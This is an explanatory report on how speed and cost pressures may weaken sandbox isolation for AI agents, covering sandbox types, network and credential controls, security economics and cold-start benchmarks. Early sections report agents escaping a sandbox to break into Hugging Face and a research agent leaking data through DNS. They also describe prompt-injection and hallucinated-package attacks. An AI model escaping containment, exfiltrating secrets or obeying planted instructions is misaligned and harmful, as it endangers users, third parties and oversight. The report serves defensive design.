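# How performance and cost pressure push AI agent deployments toward weaker isolation

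## What isolating an agent means, and the choices on offer

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call web services, then reads the results and continues. It often runs code that it wrote seconds earlier or downloaded from the internet, and that no person has looked at. Operators can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside can reach. Sandboxes vary widely in isolation strength, meaning how much must go wrong before code inside one can affect the machine it runs on (the host) or that machine's other users. Stronger sandboxes have a reputation for being slower and more expensive, so it is natural to suspect that teams under pressure to work quickly and cheaply settle for weaker isolation than the risks they already know about would justify.

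### One ordinary job

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to fix a failing test. The agent installs a package, edits two files, runs the tests and proposes the change to the team's repository. The machine it works on also holds a GitHub token and a key for paid model calls. If a hosting company owns the machine, other customers' jobs run there too.

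No agent can do this job in complete isolation. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a paper on an open-source sandbox, points out that everything the agent needs is also a way to do harm. It needs the network to install packages, but it can also use the network to send data out. It needs credentials, but it can send any credential it can read to anyone. It has to hand back its changes, which may include scripts that run automatically on the next push, possibly without review.

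According to Engineer's Codex's *What every dev should know about AI sandboxes*, the usual threat with agents is a confident mistake, such as deleting a directory the agent took for scratch space, rather than malice. The developer who chose the setup, or their employer, bears most of the resulting loss.

Other failures can harm people besides the agent's user. In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions for the agent in a README or web page. If the agent follows them and sends out the GitHub token, the victims include everyone whose data the token unlocks. A malicious package can steal the token through its install script without fooling the model. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists a variant specific to language models, in which the model invents a package name and the agent installs malware with that name. On a shared server, a package that exploits an operating system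 flaw can reach other customers, who had no say in how the host was isolated.

An agent can also understand its task but pursue it recklessly, treating a barrier as another obstacle to get past. This can harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### From no sandbox to a full virtual machine

Most of the options differ in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls hardware, memory and files. A program asks the kernel for access to these through system calls. Linux has more than 350 kinds of system call, and a bug in how the kernel handles any of them could give a program control of the whole machine.

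With no sandbox, the agent's commands run with all the rights of the user who started it, and there is no computing overhead. The usual safeguard is a person who approves each command. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, and Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Unlike isolation, approval doesn't limit what a command can access once it is running.

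The lightest real sandbox is a set of operating-system rules on a process. Linux has seccomp, which filters system calls, and Landlock, which restricts access to files; macOS has Seatbelt. The kernel checks the process's requests against the rules, so programs run at nearly full speed and no second operating system takes up memory. But the process still calls the host's kernel directly, so an attack through any call the rules permit reaches the host. The gVisor project, which offers a competing approach, describes such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise".

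The rules are also hard to write, because they must be tight enough to protect the system without breaking programs. The gVisor project considers a reliable policy extremely difficult, if not impossible, to define for arbitrary programs that nobody has seen before, and an agent that installs whatever its task seems to need introduces such programs. Still, the big coding agents use such rules on a developer's own machine. OpenAI ships Codex with operating-system rules that by default block network access and limit writing to the current workspace. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's own file tools or the add-on servers it connects to.

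An isolate is a compartment inside one language runtime. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, stops the code in each isolate from reading memory outside it, even when many isolates share one operating-system process. Starting an isolate requires no new process or kernel, so it takes very little time and memory. Cloudflare runs its customers' code in isolates on its Workers service. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that the company chose them because separate processes would multiply processor use and it wanted the service to be inexpensive.

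Compatibility suffers because Workers accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly, a portable compiled format. It can't run native programs, which rules out much of a coding agent's work. Tenants also share a process, a runtime and a kernel, and Cloudflare concedes that V8's complexity gives it a larger attack surface than a virtual machine. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen showed on the live service that one isolate could read another's secrets by timing the processor, a leak Cloudflare has since mitigated.

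A container is a group of processes that kernel features isolate from the rest of the machine. Namespaces limit which files, processes and network interfaces the group can see, and control groups limit its memory and processor time. Nearly any Linux program runs unchanged in a container. But containers share the host's kernel, so, as Ghosh puts it, a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks only 44 system calls by default, according to *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020). Preparing a container's file system and namespaces also delays its start. This hardly matters for a web service that stays up for weeks, but *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter tool for agents, argues that the delay can be out of proportion for a single Python call lasting a fraction of a second.

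A user-space kernel puts an ordinary program between the sandbox and the host's kernel. gVisor is the leading example. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When a program in the sandbox requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host's kernel. Other requests, such as waiting on another process, do need the host, so the Sentry makes its own call to the host's kernel from a short permitted list. In the version Anjali and colleagues examined, the list had 53 entries, or 68 if the operator let the sandbox use the host's networking. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which have no code in common.

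This design slows programs that make many system calls, since each call goes through the Sentry. It also reduces compatibility, because programs inside can't use kernel features that the Sentry lacks. *Sandlock* singles out build tools that depend on system calls in subtle ways, and those are the programs a coding agent runs most. gVisor handles memory relatively well, because it can take memory from the host and return it as needed instead of reserving a fixed block in advance.

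A virtual machine goes further and has its own complete kernel, the guest kernel. The processor enforces the separation between guest and host, while a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies a simulated disk and network card. A microVM works the same way but omits most of the simulated hardware. The best-known monitor for microVMs is Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs on demand. Firecracker has no BIOS and no support for USB or displays. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) gives its size as 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a conventional monitor.

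Guests in microVMs still share the physical processor, the part of the host's kernel that manages virtualization, and the monitor process, which Firecracker restricts to 36 system calls. Booting a guest kernel adds delay. That kernel also uses memory, as does its cache of recently read files, so the same data may be in memory twice. Software that expects devices the microVM leaves out won't run. The host also needs access to virtualization hardware, which rented machines that are themselves virtual may not have.

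A full virtual machine simulates a whole computer and runs a whole operating system, so it supports the widest range of software but uses the most resources. The host must typically reserve memory for it up front and wait while it boots. It isn't obviously safer than a microVM, even though it comes last in the usual ordering, because it shares much the same things with the host and exposes far more simulated hardware, any piece of which may have bugs. The better reason to choose a full virtual machine is that some software needs one.

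### Why the ranking is only rough

A workload can use more of the host's kernel code in a sandbox with its own kernel than it does on plain Linux. Anjali and colleagues ran the same processor, network, memory and file workloads on plain Linux, in containers, and in two sandboxes with their own kernels, gVisor and Firecracker, and recorded which lines of the host's kernel executed. Plain Linux used the fewest lines. Firecracker used more, partly because virtualization needs kernel code of its own. Containers and gVisor used the most, in nearly equal amounts.

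The study describes coverage under small test programs as only a hint about security. A line of kernel code is dangerous if an attacker can steer it, and a program in a container can pass arguments of its own choosing to the host's kernel, while a program inside gVisor cannot. The experiment does show that adding a second kernel doesn't eliminate use of the host's kernel.

How an isolation method is implemented matters as much as which category it belongs to. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualization hardware alone is no reason to trust a system, and compares this to trusting a car because it has a unibody. gVisor's developers have a stake in this claim, but they support it by pointing out that the code that simulates devices for a virtual machine can be more complex than a simple system call, and often runs without a sandbox. *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud*,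 by Williams, Koller and Lum at IBM (2018), reaches a similar view. It argues that virtual machines isolate well because they make only low-level requests of the host, and that engineers can get the same narrow interface without virtualization by moving parts of the kernel into ordinary programs.

How strong each option is also depends on the threat. gVisor gives little protection against attacks that read secrets from the processor's timing. Cloudflare designed for those attacks from the start and freezes the clock while a customer's code runs. It also puts the shared process under stricter rules than a container can normally work with, including no file access, so ranking isolates below containers is a judgment about typical cases. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but declines to place macOS's Seatbelt on the same scale until someone specifies the threat. And if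 the developer gives the sandbox write access to the project folder, an agent's mistake can do the same damage to that folder under any of these options.

### The wall, the network and the keys

Everything so far concerns the compute boundary, which separates code in the sandbox from the host. If the failing-test job runs in the best virtual machine available but has open network access and the GitHub token, an agent following a planted instruction doesn't need to escape to do harm. Even with the virtual machine working perfectly, the agent could read the token and send it to a stranger's server, or attack another company's machines.

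A sandbox also needs limits on egress, the network traffic leaving it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any approach that permits egress can leak whatever the agent can read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that limits on files keep a hijacked agent from altering system files, while limits on the network keep it from leaking secrets or downloading malware. The common method is an allowlist of approved destinations. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy at the company, which requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Even with an allowlist, an approved site may pass on what the agent sends it. Data can also leave through the system that translates domain names into addresses, as OpenAI found in September 2026 when a research agent used it to reach an outside chatbot.

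Protecting credentials is a separate matter. *Sandboxing and AI*, by the security engineer akingscote (2026), lists compute isolation, the network boundary and data protection as distinct layers. The safest key is one the agent never holds. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real key to approved requests on their way out. In Ghosh's design, the agent sees only a placeholder. A proxy on the host swaps in the real value for named destinations and blocks the placeholder everywhere else. Codex's cloud version deletes configured secrets before the agent starts work.

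A microVM uses memory and takes time to boot. A network allowlist adds very little of either, but someone has to find out which sites a job needs, and installs fail when the list is wrong. If teams leave the network open, the price of computing is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

### The claim and its rivals

The suspicion that speed and cost weaken isolation holds only if three things are true. Stronger isolation must be slower, use more memory or cost more money. The people who choose a sandbox must notice this, and it must lead them to choose less isolation than they otherwise would. The suspicion also assumes that the weaker choice is too weak for the known risks, which will sometimes be false. A throwaway job with no secrets and no network access may need nothing stronger than a container.

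*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon engineers, gives the standard account of the trade-off between isolation and overhead. It describes the traditional choice as one between virtual machines, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead. The paper calls that trade-off unacceptable for a public cloud and presents Amazon's virtual machine monitor, also named Firecracker, as a way to avoid it. Until then, Lambda had run on conventional virtual machines. In this well-known case, pressure to reduce overhead led to a strong boundary with less overhead. Few teams that deploy agents could write their own virtual machine monitor, but they can now use Amazon's.

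Four other explanations could also account for weak sandboxes. One is habit, reinforced by default settings. Claude Code leaves individual developers to opt into isolation, whereas Codex turns its isolation rules on by default. Both rely on operating-system features that add almost no overhead, so overhead is unlikely to explain any difference in their users' protection. Habit also seems to affect whole organisations. Anthropic says custom containers are the most common path for those that already have container infrastructure, which suggests that a company's existing systems strongly influence its choice.

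In Anthropic's comparison, stronger isolation takes more effort to set up, except when Anthropic manages the virtual machine. The comparison rates setup effort as minimal or low for operating-system rules, medium to high for containers and high for a virtual machine that the user sets up. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in a full virtual machine but require only a subscription and, for work on a GitHub repository, a connected account. One answer option in Prasakis's survey of agent users was having to set up everything from scratch (shell, tools, logins).

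Compatibility can limit a team's isolation options whatever its budget. Claude Code's command sandbox does not run natively on Windows. Inside an unprivileged container, it works only with the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting, so users who want the sandbox as a second boundary within the container must accept a weaker version of it.

The claim that cost pressure weakens isolation becomes almost impossible to refute if "cost" includes setup effort and lost compatibility. The version worth testing covers only the delay, computing and money that isolation requires each time it runs, because those problems have different remedies. For example, cheaper microVMs would not lead a developer who never opens the settings menu to choose stronger isolation.

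Misconfiguration differs from all of these because nobody chose the weak boundary. A team can choose strong isolation and take on its overhead without getting the protection. For example, Anthropic's sandbox runtime puts a whole agent process behind operating-system rules. On Linux, it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent clones ten minutes later. A team that hasn't read that part of the documentation will believe it does.

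## The economic theory of paying for isolation

A team deciding whether to buy stronger isolation has two yearly sums to compare. The first is the price, which has two parts. C is the running cost: the extra computing, memory and delay each time a sandbox runs. K is the effort of switching, including setup work and repairs to software that stops working, spread over the years the team expects to keep the new sandbox. The second sum is the loss the team expects to avoid. Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of a breach, L is the total loss from a breach, whoever suffers it, and s is the share of L that lands on the deployer, the organisation running the agent. A deployer that only wants to come out ahead on average buys the stronger sandbox if

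C + K < s × Δp × L

The hypothesis that speed and cost pressures weaken isolation concerns C, while setup effort and lost compatibility count toward K. Misconfiguration reduces Δp without changing the price of isolation. Habit has no symbol in the model because a team that keeps its existing setup out of habit never makes the comparison.

Suppose a stronger sandbox costs a company $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points, and a breach would cost everyone affected a combined $50 million. The sandbox saves an expected $1 million a year, for a net gain to society of $800,000. But if the company bears only a tenth of the loss, its own expected saving is $100,000, so it declines to buy the sandbox even though it has judged the risk correctly. It would buy only if its share of the loss, s, exceeded 0.2.

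The split between C and K determines whether cheaper computing could change the company's decision. If running costs make up $150,000 of the price, they must fall by more than two-thirds to change it. If switching alone costs $120,000 a year, the decision stays the same even if computing is free.

Teams rarely know Δp or L. Δp also depends on the network rules and credentials around the sandbox. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from traces, the records of what an agent did, by labelling each trace with the value of the assets involved and the loss someone could claim. Experts audited 300 traces and accepted 295 of the labels unchanged. Such records could improve estimates of L, but not of Δp, because they don't show how often a microVM would have stayed secure where a container failed.

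### Who bears the loss

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compares how countries handled disputes over cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

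These countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a deployer with a small s may spend a lot on security and spend it badly. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence of strong isolation.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon or Microsoft. The same difference could apply to a single agent. Its owner has a strong reason to stop it from deleting the company's repository and much less reason to stop it from attacking a stranger's server.

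Anderson also argues that it can be rational to ship early and fix security later, because in software markets where each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, the first firm to grow large tends to win. Compulsory security also makes work harder for the outside developers a young platform needs to attract. This pressure comes from the months of engineering before a launch, which belong to K, so it would remain even if every sandbox started instantly. A team that blames "speed" for its weak isolation could mean either time to launch or sandbox performance.

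Recent work applies the same reasoning to AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies keep the immediate gains from deploying AI whose work nobody has verified, while other people, now or in the future, bear much of the cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent's mistakes involve many parties, including the model's provider, the application's developer, the deployer and the human supervisor. If several of them could each reduce the harm, any party that faces no loss will tend to invest too little in doing so. The human who approves the last step may face a loss while the designer of the component that caused the error does not. Similarly, a user who clicks "approve" could face a loss while the vendor that left isolation off by default does not.

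Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI supplier that sells to several competing companies. Accidents directly cost the companies money, but not the supplier. The companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The supplier may spend too little, since its fees don't capture the full benefit. Safety spending in the model goes on training data, and the model excludes catastrophic risks, so its results apply to sandboxes only by analogy. The good effect of competition also depends on accidents hurting the company that has them, so a company gains no advantage over its rivals by preventing breaches that harm only outsiders.

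### How much is worth spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend when it can buy security a dollar at a time. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Spending z dollars lowers that chance to S(z, v). L is narrower here than above: it is the firm's own loss multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The expected net benefit of spending z is

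[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

A firm should keep spending on isolation until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Each dollar reduces that loss by less than the one before, so the firm reaches that point while some risk remains.

Gordon and Loeb solve the problem for two families of breach function. One is S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. If v = 0.5, L = $400,000, α = 0.00001 and β = 1, a firm that spends nothing expects to lose $200,000. Its best choice is to spend about $41,000, or 21% of that expected loss, which still leaves attackers a 35% chance of success. A firm can therefore spend the right amount and still be breached, so an incident report doesn't prove that the victim spent too little just by showing that a breach occurred.

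For both families of breach functions, the best amount to spend on security is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This result assumes that the firm cares only about averages, counts only its own losses and faces no catastrophic loss. It also assumes that the firm already has some security, so new spending carries no fixed cost, and that it can buy protection in small increments. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound holds for other breach functions.

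Sandboxes violate the last two assumptions, so the 37% figure is not a ceiling on what a team should pay for isolation. Switching has a fixed cost, and a team can't buy a fraction of a microVM. If a single $90,000 purchase would eliminate an expected loss of $100,000, a firm should make it, even though the price is 90% of the loss.

The case for spending nothing does carry over. If the potential loss is small enough, even the first dollar of protection saves less than a dollar. Fixed costs widen the range of cases in which a firm should spend nothing. In the second family of functions, S(z, v) = v^(αz+1), a firm should also spend nothing on extremely vulnerable information, because protection reduces the risk too little to justify its cost.

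Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends the model to firms that choose how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend defending it. In the basic version, the chance of a breach is deployment divided by the sum of deployment and defence. Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI broader access before their controls are ready, so a breach does more damage. If the damage per unit of deployment is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on AI-specific defence. If it is 4, the firm should spend one unit on defence for each unit of deployment, which still leaves a 50% chance of a breach.

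Some firms in Choi's model respond to heavy potential losses by deploying AI less. A company with a small isolation budget might therefore be one that keeps its agents away from anything valuable. Choi also treats containment design as inherited from years of earlier decisions. Because rebuilding it gets steeply more expensive, a firm may knowingly leave a gap, which Choi calls "rational security debt". The rebuilding expense is a form of K that cheaper computing would not remove. These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, and Choi does not test them against firms' actual choices of sandbox.

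### Buyers who can see speed but not strength

A customer comparing sandbox hosts can measure price and startup time in an afternoon, but isolation strength is much harder to check. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Anderson gives the example of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones (lemons) worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

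The same could happen with sandboxes. For example, customers might be willing to pay 12 cents an hour for a strong sandbox and 8 cents for a weak one, while hosts can supply them for 11 cents and 6 cents, so both are worth selling. But if half the hosts offer each kind and customers can't tell them apart, customers will pay only the average, 10 cents. A host selling strong sandboxes then loses a cent an hour and must either leave the market or quietly weaken its product. In this case cost does drive the choice, because customers won't pay extra for strength they can't see.

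The comparison with used cars is imperfect because many hosts publish the isolation method they use, so a customer can at least tell gVisor from an ordinary container. Customers have a harder time seeing how well a host configures that method and how quickly it installs fixes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares sandbox engines on attack surface, past vulnerabilities, speed of patching and other points that few customers would investigate themselves.

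The argument also depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. The lemons model fits a host that hides that its kernel is unpatched, but it doesn't fit undiscovered bugs in the Linux kernel, because nobody knows how many there are. Akerlof notes that when both sides share the same estimate of quality, trade continues at a price that reflects that estimate.

Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licences. Independent testing is another remedy, though Anderson warns that it matters who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. Later schemes let vendors choose and pay the evaluator, and vendors looked for the most lenient one.

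### When one company's safety depends on another's

A company's incentive to protect itself can also depend on what other companies do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) introduced this problem using the example of airlines that screen their own passengers' bags but accept unscreened bags from other airlines. A similar case for agents would be two companies that install each other's software packages. Using the paper's numbers, each company would lose $1,000 in a breach. Without isolation, a company has a 20% chance of a breach that starts in its own systems. If the other company lacks isolation, it also has a 10% chance of a breach that spreads from that company. Isolation costs $185 and stops only breaches that start in a company's own systems.

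| Expected cost to each | B isolates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A isolates** | A: $185, B: $185 | A: $285, B: $200 |
| **A does not** | A: $200, B: $285 | A: $280, B: $280 |

If B isolates, A pays $185 with isolation and $200 without it, so A isolates too. If B doesn't, A pays $285 with isolation and $280 without it, so A goes without. B faces the same costs, so neither company gains by changing its choice alone, whether both isolate or neither does. Economists call these two stable outcomes Nash equilibria. Two companies can therefore remain without isolation even though each pays $95 more than if both isolated.

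When isolation costs less than $180, each company isolates whatever the other does. Between $180 and $200, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a credible promise could be enough to get both to isolate. Above $200, neither isolates. At $220, both would still be better off if both isolated, but each would back out even if it trusted the other, so they would need a fine, a subsidy or a rule. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same spillover between neighbours to derive a theorem that institutions underinvest in security.

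The problem is worse in larger networks. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computers, an infection on one machine can spread to all the others. With the same odds, the most a company would pay for isolation regardless of what the others do falls from $180 with two companies to about $77 with ten and about $1 with fifty.

A shared server has a similar problem, because a sandbox around one customer's job confines that job but doesn't stop a neighbour's job from breaking out. The server's owner can solve this by imposing one isolation method on every customer, but companies that install each other's packages have no common owner to do this. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows how to find the smallest group whose switch would tip everyone else into the better outcome, and shows that this group is also the cheapest to win over. *When Does Regulation by Insurance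 Work?* (2025) reports that insurers, who might seem well placed to organise such a switch, have so far struggled with these coordination problems.

Spillovers can also lead companies to spend too much on protection. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who picks the most rewarding target. Each defender's protection diverts the attacker to someone else, so defenders overspend to avoid being the target. They may still underinvest in sharing signs of attack, though the paper argues this point by analogy. The overspending result requires an attacker who chooses among victims and can tell how well each is protected. It doesn't apply to an agent that deletes the wrong directory, because there is no attacker to divert.

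### When refusing protection makes sense

People can reasonably turn down protection even when they bear the losses themselves. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) defends computer users who ignore security advice, arguing that advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the probability of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user a year. Advice that takes more than about one second a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

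Herley argues partly that banks usually refund victims of online fraud, so users have little to lose and their s is small too. Herley also argues that the burden of following some advice exceeds all the harm it could prevent, whoever bears that harm. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes about six hours a year. Herley estimates that the average user loses just over two minutes a year to cleaning up after phishing, so this advice would not be worth following even at s = 1.

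The same arithmetic helps explain approval fatigue. A developer who sees 100 approval requests a day and spends five seconds on each will spend nearly 35 hours on them in a 250-day working year. If the prompts remove a 1% yearly chance of disaster, that time is justified only if the disaster would use up at least 3,500 hours or so of work. A sandbox takes effort to set up but then needs little attention, so Herley's argument is much stronger against approval prompts than against isolation.

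Herley concedes that data on attacks is scarce and that much security advice is beneficial. The average harm is also hard to learn from experience when most of it comes from rare events. A company with a 2% yearly chance of a breach has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. Most such companies would conclude that protection had been a waste, even if it was worth more than it cost.

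Weak isolation is easiest to justify when a breach would do little damage, as in a sandbox that runs students' sorting exercises with no keys and no network access. If the worst plausible loss is $10,000, cutting the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points is worth $200. Even a deployer that bore the whole loss would have no good reason to pay $200,000 for that reduction. But L includes harm to strangers' machines and to other users of a shared server, so it can be large even when the sandbox holds no valuable data.

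### Telling the explanations apart

A team's reason for picking a container over a microVM can't be inferred from the choice alone. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a study of the software that connects models to tools, found that 17% of the projects it examined had no isolation and 31% used containers. Those shares are consistent with every explanation above, but the explanations differ in what they predict would change a team's choice.

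| Main cause of weak isolation | What should strengthen it | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Cheaper or faster strong sandboxes | A new default that users can easily switch off |
| Setup effort | Ready-made sandboxes at the same running cost | Lower running cost with the same setup work |
| Habit and defaults | Turning isolation on by default | Lower prices |
| Compatibility | Support for more programs and operating systems | Lower prices for users whose tools still fail |
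| Small share of the loss | Making deployers bear more of it | Better information about other people's losses |
| Strength that buyers can't see | Trusted tests and guarantees | Faster startup |
| Misconfiguration | Automatic checks and simpler settings | Buying a stronger type of sandbox |
| Little to lose | More valuable data or wider access | Warnings about worst cases |

If cost drives the choice of isolation, falling prices should increase adoption, starting with teams that were already close to buying. If defaults drive it, a price cut should have almost no effect, while a new default should change behaviour within weeks even if the price stays the same. Prasakis describes a year in which many new agent sandboxes appeared but adoption seemed to stay limited. Cost alone doesn't easily explain this to the extent that the new tools were free and lightweight, though they still took effort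 to find and set up.

A single price cut is a poor test on its own. In the worked example, a company with s = 0.1 that compares costs carefully still doesn't respond when the total cost of isolation falls from $200,000 to $120,000, because isolation would save it only $100,000. Price cuts also tend to arrive with easier setup, as when a host starts offering microVMs as a managed service, so either change could explain a rise in adoption. Cases where only the price or only the ease of setup changed would provide the clearest evidence.

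Cost can also influence vendors' choices while defaults influence users' choices. A vendor might leave strong isolation off by default because running a microVM for every free user would be expensive, and its users might then keep that setting. If so, lower prices should lead vendors to change their defaults, and users' protection should change only after that.

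## Laboratory measurements of startup time and overhead

Speed can push a team toward a weaker sandbox only if the stronger one starts or runs noticeably slower. Researchers and vendors have recently measured both startup time and running speed, and several of them sell or promote a product they tested. They usually measure the cold start, which is the time from requesting a new sandbox until it does useful work, but they disagree about when to stop timing. One tester stops when a virtual machine has booted, while another waits until a coding agent inside it answers a request.

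### Where the wait comes from

Before an agent's code can run, the host usually has to fetch and unpack an image, which is a packaged copy of the files the sandbox will contain. It then creates the isolation boundary, starts a language runtime such as Python inside it, and loads the packages the code imports. Of these steps, only creating the boundary depends directly on the type of isolation.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster sandboxes for agents, timed the startup of a sandbox whose image included three Python packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK). The host had none of the image stored and downloaded it over a one-gigabit-per-second link. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Of that time, downloading and unpacking the layer with the three packages took 15.0 seconds, and starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1 seconds. Even if creating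 the isolation boundary had taken no time, the wait would have been more than 15 seconds.

Keeping the package files on the host avoids downloading them, but they still take time to load. In the same study, importing each package from a large shared image already on disk took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds. Compiling Python source into bytecode, the form Python runs, took more than half of that time. With the bytecode compiled in advance, importing still took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds.

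A carefully chosen image doesn't fully solve this, because an agent decides what to do next only after seeing the last result. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded agent sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

Startup can take much longer than 17 seconds. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents on tasks that took a median of 8.1 minutes from start to finish, and starting the container and the agent accounted for 31–48% of the total. Strong isolation can't explain these waits of minutes, because the agents ran in containers, which are among the lighter isolation boundaries.

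### Snapshots and warm pools

A snapshot lets a host compile and import packages only once. The host starts a sandbox, loads the packages, and saves a copy of the sandbox's memory and disk. Later sandboxes start from that copy with the packages already in memory. When Sivaraman and colleagues restored snapshots of the three packages, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

They also restored 50 snapshots of different sizes and fitted a line to the results:

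restore time = 0.32 seconds + 0.0031 seconds × size in megabytes

Readie runs each script in a gVisor container, which takes a fixed 0.32 seconds to create. Restoring a 100-megabyte snapshot takes about 0.63 seconds, including that fixed time. One snapshot holding every package would be slow to restore, while a separate snapshot for each combination of packages in the tests would fill 279 gigabytes. Readie instead stores a few dozen shared snapshots and picks the one that should be quickest for each script.

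On 1,535 test scripts, a sandbox that installed its packages on request took an average of about 17 seconds to get ready, compared with 0.77 seconds with Readie. Both setups used gVisor as the isolation boundary, so the wait fell by a factor of 22 with no change in isolation strength.

Snapshots matter even more for microVMs. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on storing snapshots, explains that systems without a separate guest kernel can start a new sandbox by forking, which means copying a running process and letting the copy share its memory. A new microVM, however, needs its own virtual processors, network card and disk, plus records in the host kernel that track them, and can't share these with another VM. Restoring a snapshot is therefore the main way to shorten a microVM's cold start.

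In June, Amazon Web Services launched Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running code written by users or AI (AWS, 2026). It turns each customer's image into a snapshot, so customers get the faster start without building anything themselves.

Some of the startup delay may only be postponed. Many systems restore memory lazily, fetching each piece when the program first accesses it. The program then pauses during its first moments of work, after a startup benchmark has ended.

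A host can also keep a warm pool of sandboxes, which it starts in advance and leaves idle until needed. *Benchmarks*, from agentkernel, a project that runs commands in a choice of sandboxes, reports the time from issuing a command that prints one word to seeing its output. The command took 800 milliseconds in a new Firecracker microVM and 195 milliseconds in one from a pool of three to five.

The pool is fast partly because it reuses machines. Each microVM returns to the pool after a command, and about 95% of commands run in one that has already run something else. If those commands belong to different users, the second user's code runs in a machine that still holds whatever the first user's code left behind. Pressure for speed can therefore weaken isolation even when the vendor truthfully advertises a microVM. A pool that discards each machine after one job avoids this problem but has to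 keep booting replacements.

### AWS MicroVMs against Cloudflare Containers

Alchemy's *Benchmarking Cloudflare Containers vs AWS MicroVMs*, from July 2026, reports 700 cold starts on the two services. Alchemy makes a tool for deploying software to both, and the article promotes using them together. Timing began with the request for a new sandbox and, for a trivial web server, ended at the first successful reply. For opencode, a coding agent of about 100 megabytes, timing ended once the agent had passed a health check and opened a working session.

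| Seconds until usable | Median | 95th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| opencode on AWS | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| opencode on Cloudflare | 10.5 | 15.6 | 58.6 |
| Trivial server on AWS | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Trivial server on Cloudflare | 1.7 | 23.9 | 47.3 |

The test doesn't measure the overhead that a virtual machine adds, because both services run the customer's code inside one. The microVMs did better with the heavier program, and the product names suggest that they were compared with ordinary containers. However, Cloudflare's documentation states that each container instance runs inside its own virtual machine.

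The main difference is that AWS resumes every start from a snapshot, while Cloudflare's service starts the image from scratch each time. AWS takes the snapshot while building the image, after the program has started and initialised. Replacing the trivial server with opencode therefore added 0.7 seconds to the median on AWS and 8.8 seconds on Cloudflare. Memory doesn't explain the gap, since the opencode sandbox had four gibibytes on Cloudflare and one on AWS.

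Alchemy also tested the services under different loads. It started AWS sandboxes one at a time, because an earlier attempt to start five at once had hit AWS's limit of five launches a second for new accounts, but it started Cloudflare sandboxes ten at a time. Alchemy blames Cloudflare's platform for the occasional waits of 20 seconds or more, but the heavier load may account for some of them.

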